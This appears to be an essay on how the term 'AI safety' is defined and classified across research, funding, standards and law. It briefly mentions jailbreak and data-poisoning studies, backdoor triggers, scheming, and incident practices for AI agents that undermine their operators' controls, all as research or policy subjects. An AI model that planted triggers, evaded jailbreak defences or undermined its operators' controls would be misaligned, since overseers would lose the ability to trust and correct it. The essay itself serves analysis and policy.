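A detector that misses children may kill someone if a car relies on it to brake, but the same biased model does little damage if a shop uses it to count passers-by. Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system in its surroundings, so she would presumably call the car unsafe but not the shop's counter.

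Deployment can also change who suffers. Suppose judges give one year in prison to low-risk defendants and three years to high-risk ones, and the risk score has false positive rates of 30% for one group and 7.5% for another. Chouldechova shows that, among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in sentence is the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference between the rates:

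24 months × (0.30 − 0.075) = 5.4 months.

Among people who would not have committed another crime, members of the group with more false positives therefore serve 5.4 months longer on average. But if a probation service used the same score to decide who gets help with housing and work, a high-risk score would be an advantage, and the errors would harm people who needed help but were scored as low-risk.

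So the deployment largely determines whether a bias does harm, and how much. The bias still matters because it determines who bears the harm. What the system replaces matters too. Einarsson and colleagues note that "safe" could mean doing no harm, or doing less harm than whatever came before. If a biased score replaced an even more biased judge, defendants as a group would be better off, but someone who got a longer sentence because of the score's bias would still have just as much reason to complain.

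Stereotyped pictures fit this approach less well, because the harm is hard to locate in any one deployment. A single picture of a female nurse in a school presentation hurts nobody. If hundreds of millions of pictures repeat the pattern, they might discourage boys from considering nursing, though the effect would be hard to measure or trace to a particular picture. Einarsson and colleagues argue that the scale of a system matters as much as the severity of each harm. An engineer who reviewed one school's use of the generator would have no reason to object, so only the developer or a regulator is likely to see the problem.

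Developers of widely used models also have to test for bias before they know about every deployment. The developer of a pedestrian detector may not know whether a customer makes cars or counts shoppers, but she can publish separate miss rates for adults and children. A shop could reasonably ignore a difference between the rates, while a carmaker would need to fix it or buy a different detector.

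## Loose use of the word safety and its cost to research

If "safety" covers a stereotyped picture of a nurse, it is unclear what the word excludes. Some critics say that people in AI now use it for any property they want a system to have. If so, researchers may struggle to test whether a model has become safer, measure how much safety work is being done, or get funding for the right projects.

### How the word widened

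The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term *concept creep* in 2016 for the gradual widening of the meanings of words connected with harm. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant aggression between children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. People now also use it for milder behaviour, such as a single act not meant to hurt, and for other kinds of behaviour, such as adults shunning a colleague.

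Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has widened in both ways in discussions of AI. They start from the traditional engineering definition, which covers only harm to health, property and the environment. They chose it because many writers treat AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering, industrial standards already use it, and engineers broadly agree on what it means.

Fearnley and Habli describe two new kinds of harm. One is injustice, such as discriminatory hiring or damage to democracy, and the other is human extinction or a permanent loss of control to machines. The milder harms are mostly psychological. For example, researchers now test whether chatbots make people anxious, lonely or dependent. Fearnley and Habli think AI itself caused much of this change, since older control systems could not hold personal conversations or choose what millions of people read.

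They list benefits and drawbacks of the widening but don't say whether it is good or bad overall. One benefit is that developers look for more of the ways a system can hurt people and may notice how different risks combine. Another is that developers who write a safety case have to say which harms they considered and for whom.

The second benefit partly fixes a problem created by widening the meaning of "safety". A nuclear engineer didn't need to explain that "safe" referred to radiation and explosions. Still, customers learn something useful when a chatbot company has to state that it ignored loneliness.

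Fearnley and Habli say that using the word "safety" loosely leads to quarrels within the field over what matters most, and to a workload that no discipline could manage. They warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word stops being useful in practice. But they also think a strict return to the traditional list would leave out serious damage that AI systems do.

### Where to start measuring

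Extinction is a strange example of a new kind of harm, because an AI system that killed everyone would damage human health in the most traditional sense. Fearnley and Habli point out that people who worry about extinction also worry about humanity losing its power to shape its own future. That loss of control is not on the engineers' list, so it does count as a new kind of harm.

Other definitions of safety lead to different answers. Leveson's version of safety engineering already covers losses of money and information, so a leaked medical record fits her definition more easily than it fits those in industrial standards. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, an article for the news site Semafor, writes that for most of the previous decade a small group used "AI safety" for largely theoretical catastrophes, while people who studied bias considered their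 work a separate field. If that is right, the term may have referred to extinction before people who work on AI extended it to bias.

Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disagrees that the definition of safety has widened. She told Albergotti that academics and the "trust and safety" teams at technology companies had always used a broad definition, and that the British government tried to narrow it in 2023.

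Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a note that they compare safety in general with AI safety, as well as earlier usage with later. The first comparison can't show that the word's meaning has changed. A chemist calls many more substances "salt" than a cook does, but this doesn't mean the word is widening. Better evidence would be the same people using the word more broadly over time. The 2016 and 2021 research agendas provide a little, because two researchers worked on both and only the 2021 agenda made attackers a central part of the field.

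So "safety" seems to cover more in AI than in factory standards. Whether its meaning has widened within AI, and whether bias or extinction is the topic that doesn't belong, depends on whose usage one starts from.

### Complaints about the wide sense

In November 2023, governments signed a joint declaration at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, said in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023) that the declaration stretched safety beyond catastrophe and threats to life to "pretty much all values under the sun," including human rights and the UN's development goals.

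People cite this remark as a complaint about vagueness, but Tasioulas also hoped the stretching of the word was an admission that the earlier focus on extinction had been too restrictive. His description of the text is also debatable. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists safety as one of several concerns, alongside fairness, bias mitigation and privacy, and mentions the development goals as something AI could help achieve. Its discussion of "particular safety risks" covers misuse and loss of control of the most capable models, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology.

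Brent Mittelstadt, another Oxford professor, drew the opposite conclusion from the same event. In the University of Oxford's collection of comments, he complains that the summit defined safety narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. The declaration's wording supports his view better than Tasioulas's. The Bletchley summit mainly widened the list of subjects that governments were willing to discuss at a meeting with "safety" in its name.

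Loose use of the word "safety" may have been useful. An article in The Conversation suggests that the word gave industry, governments and campaigners a "politically neutral banner" to meet under. It also describes an earlier worry that a summit about "safety" would make regulation look like a technical problem for experts, when the public should also have a say in which values matter.

Albergotti compares AI with American workplaces, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that OSHA also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. No organisation could do all of this well, so he thinks people shouldn't use one term for all of AI's effects.

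This is a good argument against giving one agency every job, but different agencies can handle different kinds of safety, as they do in America for food, aviation and workplaces. Albergotti's political argument is more specific to AI. He fears that disputes over matters such as the ethnic diversity of generated pictures will damage support for work on bioweapon risks. A politician who disliked the work on diversity could attack a "safety" budget that paid for both. Separate budgets would reduce this risk, though a shared name would still make it easier for opponents to confuse the two.

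Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that people need separate names for preventing AI from killing everyone and for making bank lending fair, because it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. He also guessed that people who work on bias were broadening the word "safety" to destroy efforts against extinction. He gave no evidence for this, and Nelson's history would explain the broad usage without any such motive.

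His first argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but it claims more than he needs. A terrorist who uses AI to design a virus and an AI system that resists being switched off are also different problems, yet people who fear extinction group them together. A shared name also doesn't stop anyone from treating the problems differently. Even if their government classifies fair lending as safety, the bank's engineers can still work on it as fair lending.

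### Properties that nobody calls safety

The word "safety" does not literally cover every desirable property, despite the charge that it does. No one in these debates says that a chatbot becomes safer by answering faster or costing less. Speed contributes to safety only when a delay could cause harm, as when a car's computer has to recognise a child in time to brake.

Legitimacy is a more borderline case. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions about who may rightly hold power from AI safety. But Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar, whom Fearnley and Habli quote, wrote in *Science* that making advanced AI safe includes reducing risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. On their view, if an unaccountable official's use of AI is a risk to democracy, legitimacy is at least partly a safety matter.

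The word "safety" is used most loosely when it covers usefulness. Some researchers treat a model's ability to give answers people prefer as evidence of "alignment", and count alignment as safety. People generally prefer useful answers, so a model can score well on this kind of safety by being better at writing code.

Even a definition that only covers harm can expand in this way, because people can redescribe nearly any good as the absence of a harm. For example, one could say that an expensive medical chatbot harms the patients who can't afford it. The usual way to stop this is to distinguish between harming people and failing to help them. Patients who can't afford the chatbot are no worse off than if nobody had built it, but a patient who takes the wrong dose on its advice has been harmed. With this distinction, a definition of safety can include every harm without including every good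 quality a system might have.

### Safety scores that follow capability

If usefulness counts as safety, a company can build a more capable model and report the improvement as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this practice "safetywashing", whether or not anyone means to mislead. They tested how closely scores on common safety tests follow a model's general capability.

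They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, they calculated the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This single number, the capability score, accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. For n models without ties, the measure is

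ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8, and the test mostly repeats what the capability score already showed. If the safety ranks were 3, 5, 1, 2, 4, the sum would be 22 and ρ would be −0.1, which means that the two rankings are almost unrelated.

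For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low. The table gives some of their results for bias and resistance to attack.

| Test | What earns a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on a stereotype when the text doesn't settle the answer | −0.373 |
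| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 0.285 |
| Discrim-Eval | Making similar decisions about people of different ages, genders and races | 0.332 |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions | Finding the answer when the text does settle it | 0.768 |
| ANLI | Answering questions that people wrote to fool older models | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE | Answering questions with typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences | 0.655 |
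| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite the jailbreak | −0.314 |
| GCG jailbreaks | Refusing when a program has added text designed to break the refusal | −0.284 |

BBQ's ambiguous and unambiguous questions show how easily a score can mislead. An ambiguous question might describe a grandfather and his grandson in a phone shop and ask which of them was confused. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The unambiguous version adds a sentence identifying who was confused, so it mainly tests reading. According to Ren and colleagues, the unambiguous version was meant only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind and other developers have reported scores on it as evidence of safety.

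In the tests of resistance to attack, more capable models easily handled tricks aimed at their predecessors but were slightly worse than less capable models at resisting jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues found the same division in image classifiers. Performance on naturally confusing photographs correlated almost perfectly with general accuracy (0.979), while resistance to pictures altered by an attacker correlated negatively with it (−0.418).

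Sometimes a test mixes capability into a safety score through its arithmetic. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is lower for better models. For yes-or-no questions that a model always answers with the same confidence, it equals

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, where the first term measures calibration error and a lower total is better. A model that is 85% confident and right 95% of the time is less well calibrated but gets a much better score of 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. In Ren and colleagues' results for chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of 0.201.

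Overall, scores on about half of the safety tests largely followed the models' capability. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety test report its correlation with capability. They also want to define AI safety, for machine-learning researchers, as a set of goals that experiments can separate from making models more capable.

Under that definition, a new pedestrian detector that misses fewer children because it is better at seeing everything doesn't count as a safety improvement, though parents would reasonably call it safer. Ren and colleagues could answer that ordinary progress will bring this improvement anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that progress won't solve. That is sensible advice for choosing research topics, but it doesn't help anyone decide which detector to put in a car.

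They also deny that greater capability makes AI safer overall. On tests of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, where a high score means the model knows less, the correlations between capability and score were between −0.81 and −0.88.

The models tested are now old, and the correlations may differ for current ones. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is any good, because a test that gave random scores would also have one. They did not test for backdoors, since there was no well-established benchmark, so their results provide little evidence about data poisoning. Later writers have nevertheless adopted their central point, which underlies Fearnley and Habli's warning about mixing safety with other good properties and is partly why *Whose Safety?* counts general gains in reliability separately.

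These results offer little support to critics of the wide sense of "safety", however. The bias tests that critics would like to remove from AI safety mostly measured something distinct from capability. Several of the tests that correlated most strongly with capability are closely related to the worry about machines that outsmart their supervisors. Two tests of alignment with people's preferences had correlations of 0.787 and 0.621, and two that researchers use to study the supervision of superhuman systems had correlations of 0.777 and 0.888. Limiting "safety" to catastrophe would not exclude these tests.

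### Two counts of the same field

Loose usage also makes it hard to say how much safety research there is. In November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of academic papers for terms such as "machine learning" together with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" (*AI Safety for Everyone*, 2025). Including 117 papers found by following citations, they collected 2,783 and kept 383. They excluded papers that did not clearly give the need for safe AI as a motive and papers useful only for one narrow application.

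The review sorted its 383 papers by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training examples. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behaviour", including systems that resist correction, and a few of its papers discussed extinction. Data poisoning was classed as a type of attack, and privacy came up under both poor monitoring and badly specified systems. The review concludes that AI safety is much broader than preventing extinction and continues older work on the safety of technology.

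The search terms helped produce this result. Statisticians call a method "robust" if noise and outliers don't disturb it much, so a search for "robust" will find many papers about noise and outliers. Requiring a safety motive reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. The search terms also left out "bias", "fairness" and "privacy", so the review is a poor guide to how much safety research deals with those topics.

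*Whose Safety?* covers a much larger collection of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. The study defined safety narrowly, as work to align, understand or secure highly capable systems. It counted 2,182 safety papers, whose share of all papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

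Its sorting rules separate problems that other schemes group together. A defence for an image classifier counts as reliability, while a defence for a language model counts as safety, so a paper on the face-recognition door would probably not be a safety paper. A method for keeping training data private goes to ethics, but an attack that extracts such data from a large language model goes to safety, so one researcher's work on an attack and a defence against it could be split between two fields. Much of the noise research that dominates Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review would not count as safety.

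Although the studies define safety differently, both found that few published papers deal directly with catastrophe. In *Whose Safety?*, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. But both studies concentrated on peer-reviewed work, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that much of the discussion takes place in preprints and online forums.

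*Whose Safety?* is mainly about harm to Black people. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in their abstracts, and none named Black communities. The labelling rules normally classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics, so *Whose Safety?* describes its finding about where race research falls as "partly true by construction". To address this, it offers three measures meant not to depend on the labels.

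How often safety papers mention race depends on the labels, since the rules have already moved most papers on bias to other categories. Two other figures depend less on the labels. Of 254 papers that dealt substantially with race, in any category, only three described the harm in the language of safety. And 55% of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of the whole collection. These figures still leave out any paper on race that the language model had first sorted into reliability or general machine learning, but they show fairly clearly that researchers who study racial harm seldom call it a safety problem.

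A minister who asked how much research on AI safety her country produces could therefore get very different but competent answers. This is a real problem, but it is easy to reduce. People who count papers can publish their sorting rules, and people who quote the totals can say which definition of safety they are based on.

### Who pays for research on attacks

There is less evidence about funding. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) excluded defence against adversaries from its programme on AI safety. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded such work through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. A researcher would have looked to the NSF for money to protect a waterworks from a broken sensor, and to DARPA for money to protect it from forged readings.

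Attacks still received funding under this division, which counts against the idea that research suffers whenever a problem loses the safety label. The division may also have helped reviewers judge each proposal by a suitable standard. The projects most at risk are those that fit both programmes, such as an alarm that works whether false readings come from an attacker or a loose wire. Each funder would consider half of such a project irrelevant. But the two programmes' rules don't show how often this happened, or whether anyone gave up a good project because of it.

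A wide label, by contrast, attracts projects that don't belong. Ren and colleagues say that researchers have an incentive to describe ordinary capabilities work as safety to please funders. They also think that people treat work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Both claims seem likely, though the paper gives no figures for either. A funder could protect itself by asking applicants which harm they expect to reduce and how they would know if they had failed, since those questions are harder to answer just by calling the work safety.

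### What a narrow label costs

If only catastrophe counts as safety, people who study present harms may lose influence. After the Bletchley summit, Mittelstadt complained that governments were ignoring a decade of research on the risks of existing systems. *Whose Safety?* makes a similar argument about AI companies' published safety frameworks, in which developers set out what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Most frameworks have thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. *Whose Safety?* names Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions, and argues that the frameworks influence which tests people build, and so which research gets funded and published.

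Research on ethics grew over the period of the study, from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, which outpaced the growth of the conferences. The number of safety papers rose even faster and overtook the number of ethics papers. Governments and companies could still have given less attention to present harms, but one can't tell that from a count of conference papers.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that a focus on extinction may keep out researchers who don't share that fear, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the predictions against safety measures in general. Albergotti has nearly the opposite fear, that talk of bias will turn conservatives against those measures. Both could be right, since each emphasis would put off different people. A government that wants broad support might do better to name the particular harm each time. Some people worried about extinction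 recommend this too. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

Naming the harm doesn't help when nobody has looked for it, and this is where a narrow definition of safety does the most damage. *Whose Safety?* points to several papers, published as ethics research, which found that safety measures can harm minorities. For example, some filters that developers use to remove toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. A safety team that considers discrimination another department's subject may install such a filter, measure the fall in toxic language and report a success, while users whose ordinary remarks are blocked have to complain to someone else.

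## What the label decides in standards, law and public bodies

Officials dealing with data poisoning, training-set inference or model bias look up how their own standard or law classifies the problem, and seldom need to decide whether it belongs to AI safety. That classification can affect which manual an engineer follows, whether a company risks a fine and whether anyone pays the person who found the problem.

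### Where six schemes put the three problems

Two of the main schemes come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and both are voluntary. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, lists reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal.

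The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are laws. Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's code of practice and use it to show that they comply with the Act. The code's "Safety and Security" chapter applies only to the most powerful models. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a research database that sorts risks from many earlier lists and has no legal force.

| Scheme | Data poisoning | Training-set inference | Model bias |
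|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST risk framework** | Security | Privacy, and also security if someone takes the data itself | Fairness |
| **NIST attack taxonomy** | Attack on availability or integrity | Attack on privacy | No entry |
| **EU AI Act** | Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Cybersecurity (Article 15), as an attack on confidentiality | Data governance (Article 10) |
| **EU code, "Safety and Security" chapter** | Not one of its four named risks | Not a named risk, but can count as a risk to fundamental rights | Not a named risk, but can count as a risk to fundamental rights |
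| **California's SB 53** | Only if it could contribute to a catastrophe | Almost never | Almost never |
| **MIT AI Risk Repository** | Privacy and security | Privacy and security | Discrimination and toxicity |

None of the six puts any of the three problems simply under "safety", although several have a heading containing that word. The headings mostly divide up work, and a problem that starts under one can cause harm under another, though a critic could still cite them as official support for keeping the problems apart. NIST says that the characteristics it lists influence each other, and gives a highly secure but unfair system as an example of an undesirable one.

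The MIT repository sorts each risk twice, by subject and by cause. The sorting by cause records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. A cataloguer can therefore record that a bank meant its credit score to be biased and still list the case under discrimination, whereas the test by intent would move it to security.

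### Which manual an engineer opens

NIST takes its definition of "safe" from an international standard. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment, which are the traditional concerns of safety engineering. NIST says that risks of serious injury or death call for "the most urgent prioritization" and the most thorough management. This would apply to a pedestrian detector that misses children but not to a biased credit score, even if the score kept many people from getting a house.

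Engineers also get different guidance under each heading. For safety, they should learn from transport and healthcare, run realistic simulations and make sure someone can shut the system down. For security, they should use NIST's existing cybersecurity guidelines. For privacy, they can remove identifying details from records or release only combined figures. For fairness, they should look for bias in institutions, in data and calculations, and in how people interpret information, without assuming that a prejudiced person caused it.

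An engineer who reads only one of these manuals may cause a problem that another one covers. NIST warns that when data is scarce, privacy methods can make a system less accurate and so affect fairness. Suppose a hospital publishes the average benefit of a drug for each ethnic group. To hide individual patients, it adds a random amount, typically about 50 points, to each group's total before dividing. In a group of 5,000 patients, this moves the average by about 0.01 points. In a group of 50, the same noise moves it by about 1 point, which could make a useful drug look useless for that group.

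The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers attacks and excludes design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, so it includes the waterworks' forged readings but not its broken sensor. Bias has no entry of its own, although an attacker could create it by poisoning the data.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives each attack a code, which helps companies confirm they mean the same attack. Data poisoning is NISTAML.013 and appears under both availability and integrity. Membership inference is NISTAML.033, under privacy. For models that generate text or pictures, backdoor poisoning appears under privacy as well as integrity, so even a taxonomy devoted to attacks has no single category for poisoning. The taxonomy also lists "misaligned outputs" as an integrity violation, but only when an attacker causes them. Most researchers would call the same outputs a safety problem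 when no attacker is involved.

Neither document has the force of law, so an American bank could ignore both, though it might still break the laws against discrimination. The fairness heading may change, because NIST is revising the framework and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

### Duties under European and Californian law

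The AI Act's main duties for developers apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on what a system is used for. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, so the bank's model qualifies. The hospital's model probably qualifies if it counts as a medical device that needs outside approval. The face-recognition door may not, because the Act's rules on biometrics exempt systems that only confirm someone's identity before letting them into a building. Its developer could then escape the duty to guard against poisoning, whether or not anyone calls poisoning a safety problem, even though a poisoned door is the most obvious physical danger of the three.

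Article 15 deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. One paragraph requires high-risk systems to withstand errors and faults as far as possible. The next requires suitable measures against attacks, and lists data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality among them. If the waterworks' alarm were a high-risk system, its broken sensor would fall under the paragraph on faults and the forged readings under the one on attacks.

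Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Any one of these effects is enough for the requirement to apply, so a regulator doesn't have to show that a refused loan is a safety matter.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, a large company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

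The EU code's "Safety and Security" chapter concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must always assess these, and must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Privacy and freedom from discrimination are fundamental rights in EU law, so the chapter can cover training-set inference and bias, but only if the developer first identifies them as such risks. The chapter's security measures mainly protect the model from theft and unauthorised access, which is roughly what "security" means in the test by direction of harm.

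SB 53 requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they deal with catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

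The list limits the law to fewer cases than its numerical thresholds alone would. If a poisoned model recommended wrong doses and 60 patients died, the deaths would pass the threshold, but a wrong dose does not clearly fit any of the listed kinds. A lawyer might argue that a model obeying a hidden trigger has evaded its developer's control. No such argument exists for biased lending, even if the rejected applicants together lost several billion dollars.

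The definition also affects employees. SB 53 protects certain staff who report dangers arising from catastrophic risks, but someone who reports a biased credit score has to rely on other laws, such as those protecting people who report illegal conduct.

### Who receives a report, and who gets paid

Microsoft publishes a severity classification for AI vulnerabilities that outsiders report in its products. It puts data poisoning in a class called model manipulation and membership inference in a class for information that an attacker can infer from a model, but it has no class for bias. Security staff therefore handle reports of data poisoning and membership inference, and these reports can earn a reward if the fault is serious enough and the product is in one of Microsoft's bounty programmes.

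Google published more explicit criteria in October 2023. A report that someone could manipulate training data qualified for a reward only if the model's output could then change a victim's account or data. A report about extracting training data qualified only if the data was sensitive. A report of the trigger that made research models print gibberish would have earned nothing under these rules, because printing gibberish does not change a victim's account or data.

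In October 2025, Google opened a separate reward programme for AI products, with base rewards of up to $20,000. It excluded jailbreaks and other problems with a model's output, and told users to report them within the product. Google argued that fixing such problems takes long-term work on trends across many reports. This makes sense for bias, since one picture of a female nurse can't show a trend, but it makes less sense when an auditor has already collected 10,000 pictures and found one.

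OpenAI's reward programme of April 2023 also excluded the content of a model's answers unless the finder could show an effect on security. Reports about model behaviour went to a separate form and earned no reward. But in 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would get a model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. So a company can choose to pay for safety findings, and for findings of bias too. In 2021 Twitter ran a contest for finding bias in its picture-cropping program, with a top prize of $3,500.

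The label directly affects which faults researchers look for, because those who need an income will look for faults that somebody pays for. It doesn't follow that companies should move bias into their security programmes. Security staff would know how to close a leak of patients' records, but someone else would still have to decide which kind of equality a bank should aim for.

### Two institutes change their names

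The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle presented the change as a way to protect citizens from people who would use AI against them, and as part of the government's plan for economic growth.

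The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the explicit exclusion of bias from the AI Security Institute's work. Kyle had said that the AI Security Institute's work would not change, but it had earlier listed the effects of AI on society among the subjects it would test for, so excluding bias probably narrowed its remit.

The new name uses "security" differently from engineers. Qi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their version of the test by direction of harm was compatible with the institute's definitions. On that test, a model that helps someone make a weapon is a safety problem, so the new name makes sense only if "security" means national security, which is about who is in danger rather than whether anyone has tampered with the model.

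The renaming doesn't seem to have hurt work on poisoning, which fits either name, though bias fits only the old one. Eight months later, in October 2025, the institute and other organisations published the experiments showing that 250 documents could plant a trigger.

The United States has renamed its AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said the new centre would support American innovation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in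 official communications.

"Super intelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds people at almost everything, but NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) uses it as the new official term in a list of ordinary risk disciplines, alongside cybersecurity and privacy. Under the order, a federal official warning banks about biased credit scores would presumably have to call the bias a super intelligence problem. The order doesn't apply to statutory documents, so legal duties should keep their old wording.

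The work that people most often call AI safety has continued under the new names. ExecutiveGov reports that the centre, the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency have issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. The three bodies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour and confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work. The practices draw on existing methods for handling computer break-ins.

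The correction of Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy is a smaller example of how little a change of name can affect. In April 2025, NIST replaced the taxonomy with a version that updated the authors' affiliations, because some institutions had changed their names, and improved the text descriptions of the figures. NIST's note mentions no change to how the taxonomy classifies poisoning or inference.

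### Thirteen risks become eight

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, and two full editions have appeared. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) groups 13 risks into three categories. Bias is listed under "malfunctions", with reliability and loss of control, and has about eight pages. Privacy is listed under "systemic risks", with effects on jobs and the environment, and has about five pages. Data poisoning has no heading of its own.

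The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers eight risks, and neither bias nor privacy is among them. Both subjects no longer have their own headings, and the same is true of copyright, the environment, the concentration of the AI market in a few companies and the gap between countries in AI research. Risks to people's ability to make their own choices are new to the list.

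| Heading | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious use** | Fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | Criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| **Malfunctions** | Reliability, **bias**, loss of control | Reliability, loss of control |
| **Systemic risks** | Jobs, research divide, market concentration, environment, **privacy**, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

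The 2026 edition says in a note that its scope is narrower than that of its predecessor, which also addressed bias and privacy. It focuses on "emerging risks", meaning risks from the most capable systems. Bengio explains in his foreword that careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including a scientific panel at the United Nations, can cover the broader concerns.

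This is a decision about scope, like the one in the 2021 research agenda, and it doesn't imply that bias is harmless. The criterion also allows for milder harms. Bengio and colleagues discuss whether AI companions make some users lonelier and whether reliance on AI weakens critical thinking, the kind of harm that Fearnley and Habli see as a sign of concept creep. Good evidence doesn't rule a risk out either, since Bengio and colleagues include AI-generated media and say the evidence of harm from it is now robust. Image generators and language models still produce stereotypes as they improve, so it isn't obvious why bias doesn't count as emerging. Perhaps the best explanation is that other people were already working on bias.

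The report's narrower scope resembles the British renaming, but the similarity is weak evidence that one decision caused the other. The AI Security Institute helps to run the report's secretariat, but the writers had full control over the content and say they narrowed the scope after wide consultation.

A minister who also follows the UN panel may learn as much about bias as before, but one who assumes that a report on AI safety covers every important harm would now get a false impression unless she reads the note. India's minister for electronics and information technology writes in his foreword to the same edition that, for his country and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion. This suggests that at least one government still uses the term more broadly.

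### Has loose usage harmed policy?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organisations have redefined "safety" in a way that lowers the standards for military AI.

Khlaaf and Myers West start their argument with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on early nuclear technology. Starr held that engineers should estimate how large a risk is, while the public and its representatives decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about a one in 10,000 chance of death per person per year. Khlaaf and Myers West say that no democratic process has set such a limit for AI. AI developers have therefore been able to set their own, and they justify loose ones by pointing to an arms race with China.

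The changed vocabulary makes this harder to notice. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a preset limit in a particular use. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses safety cases to help set the limit. Other developers use them to argue that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying how likely a catastrophe would have to be before they stopped. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that military officials will assume the term has its usual meaning and approve a system with only a "veneer of safety".

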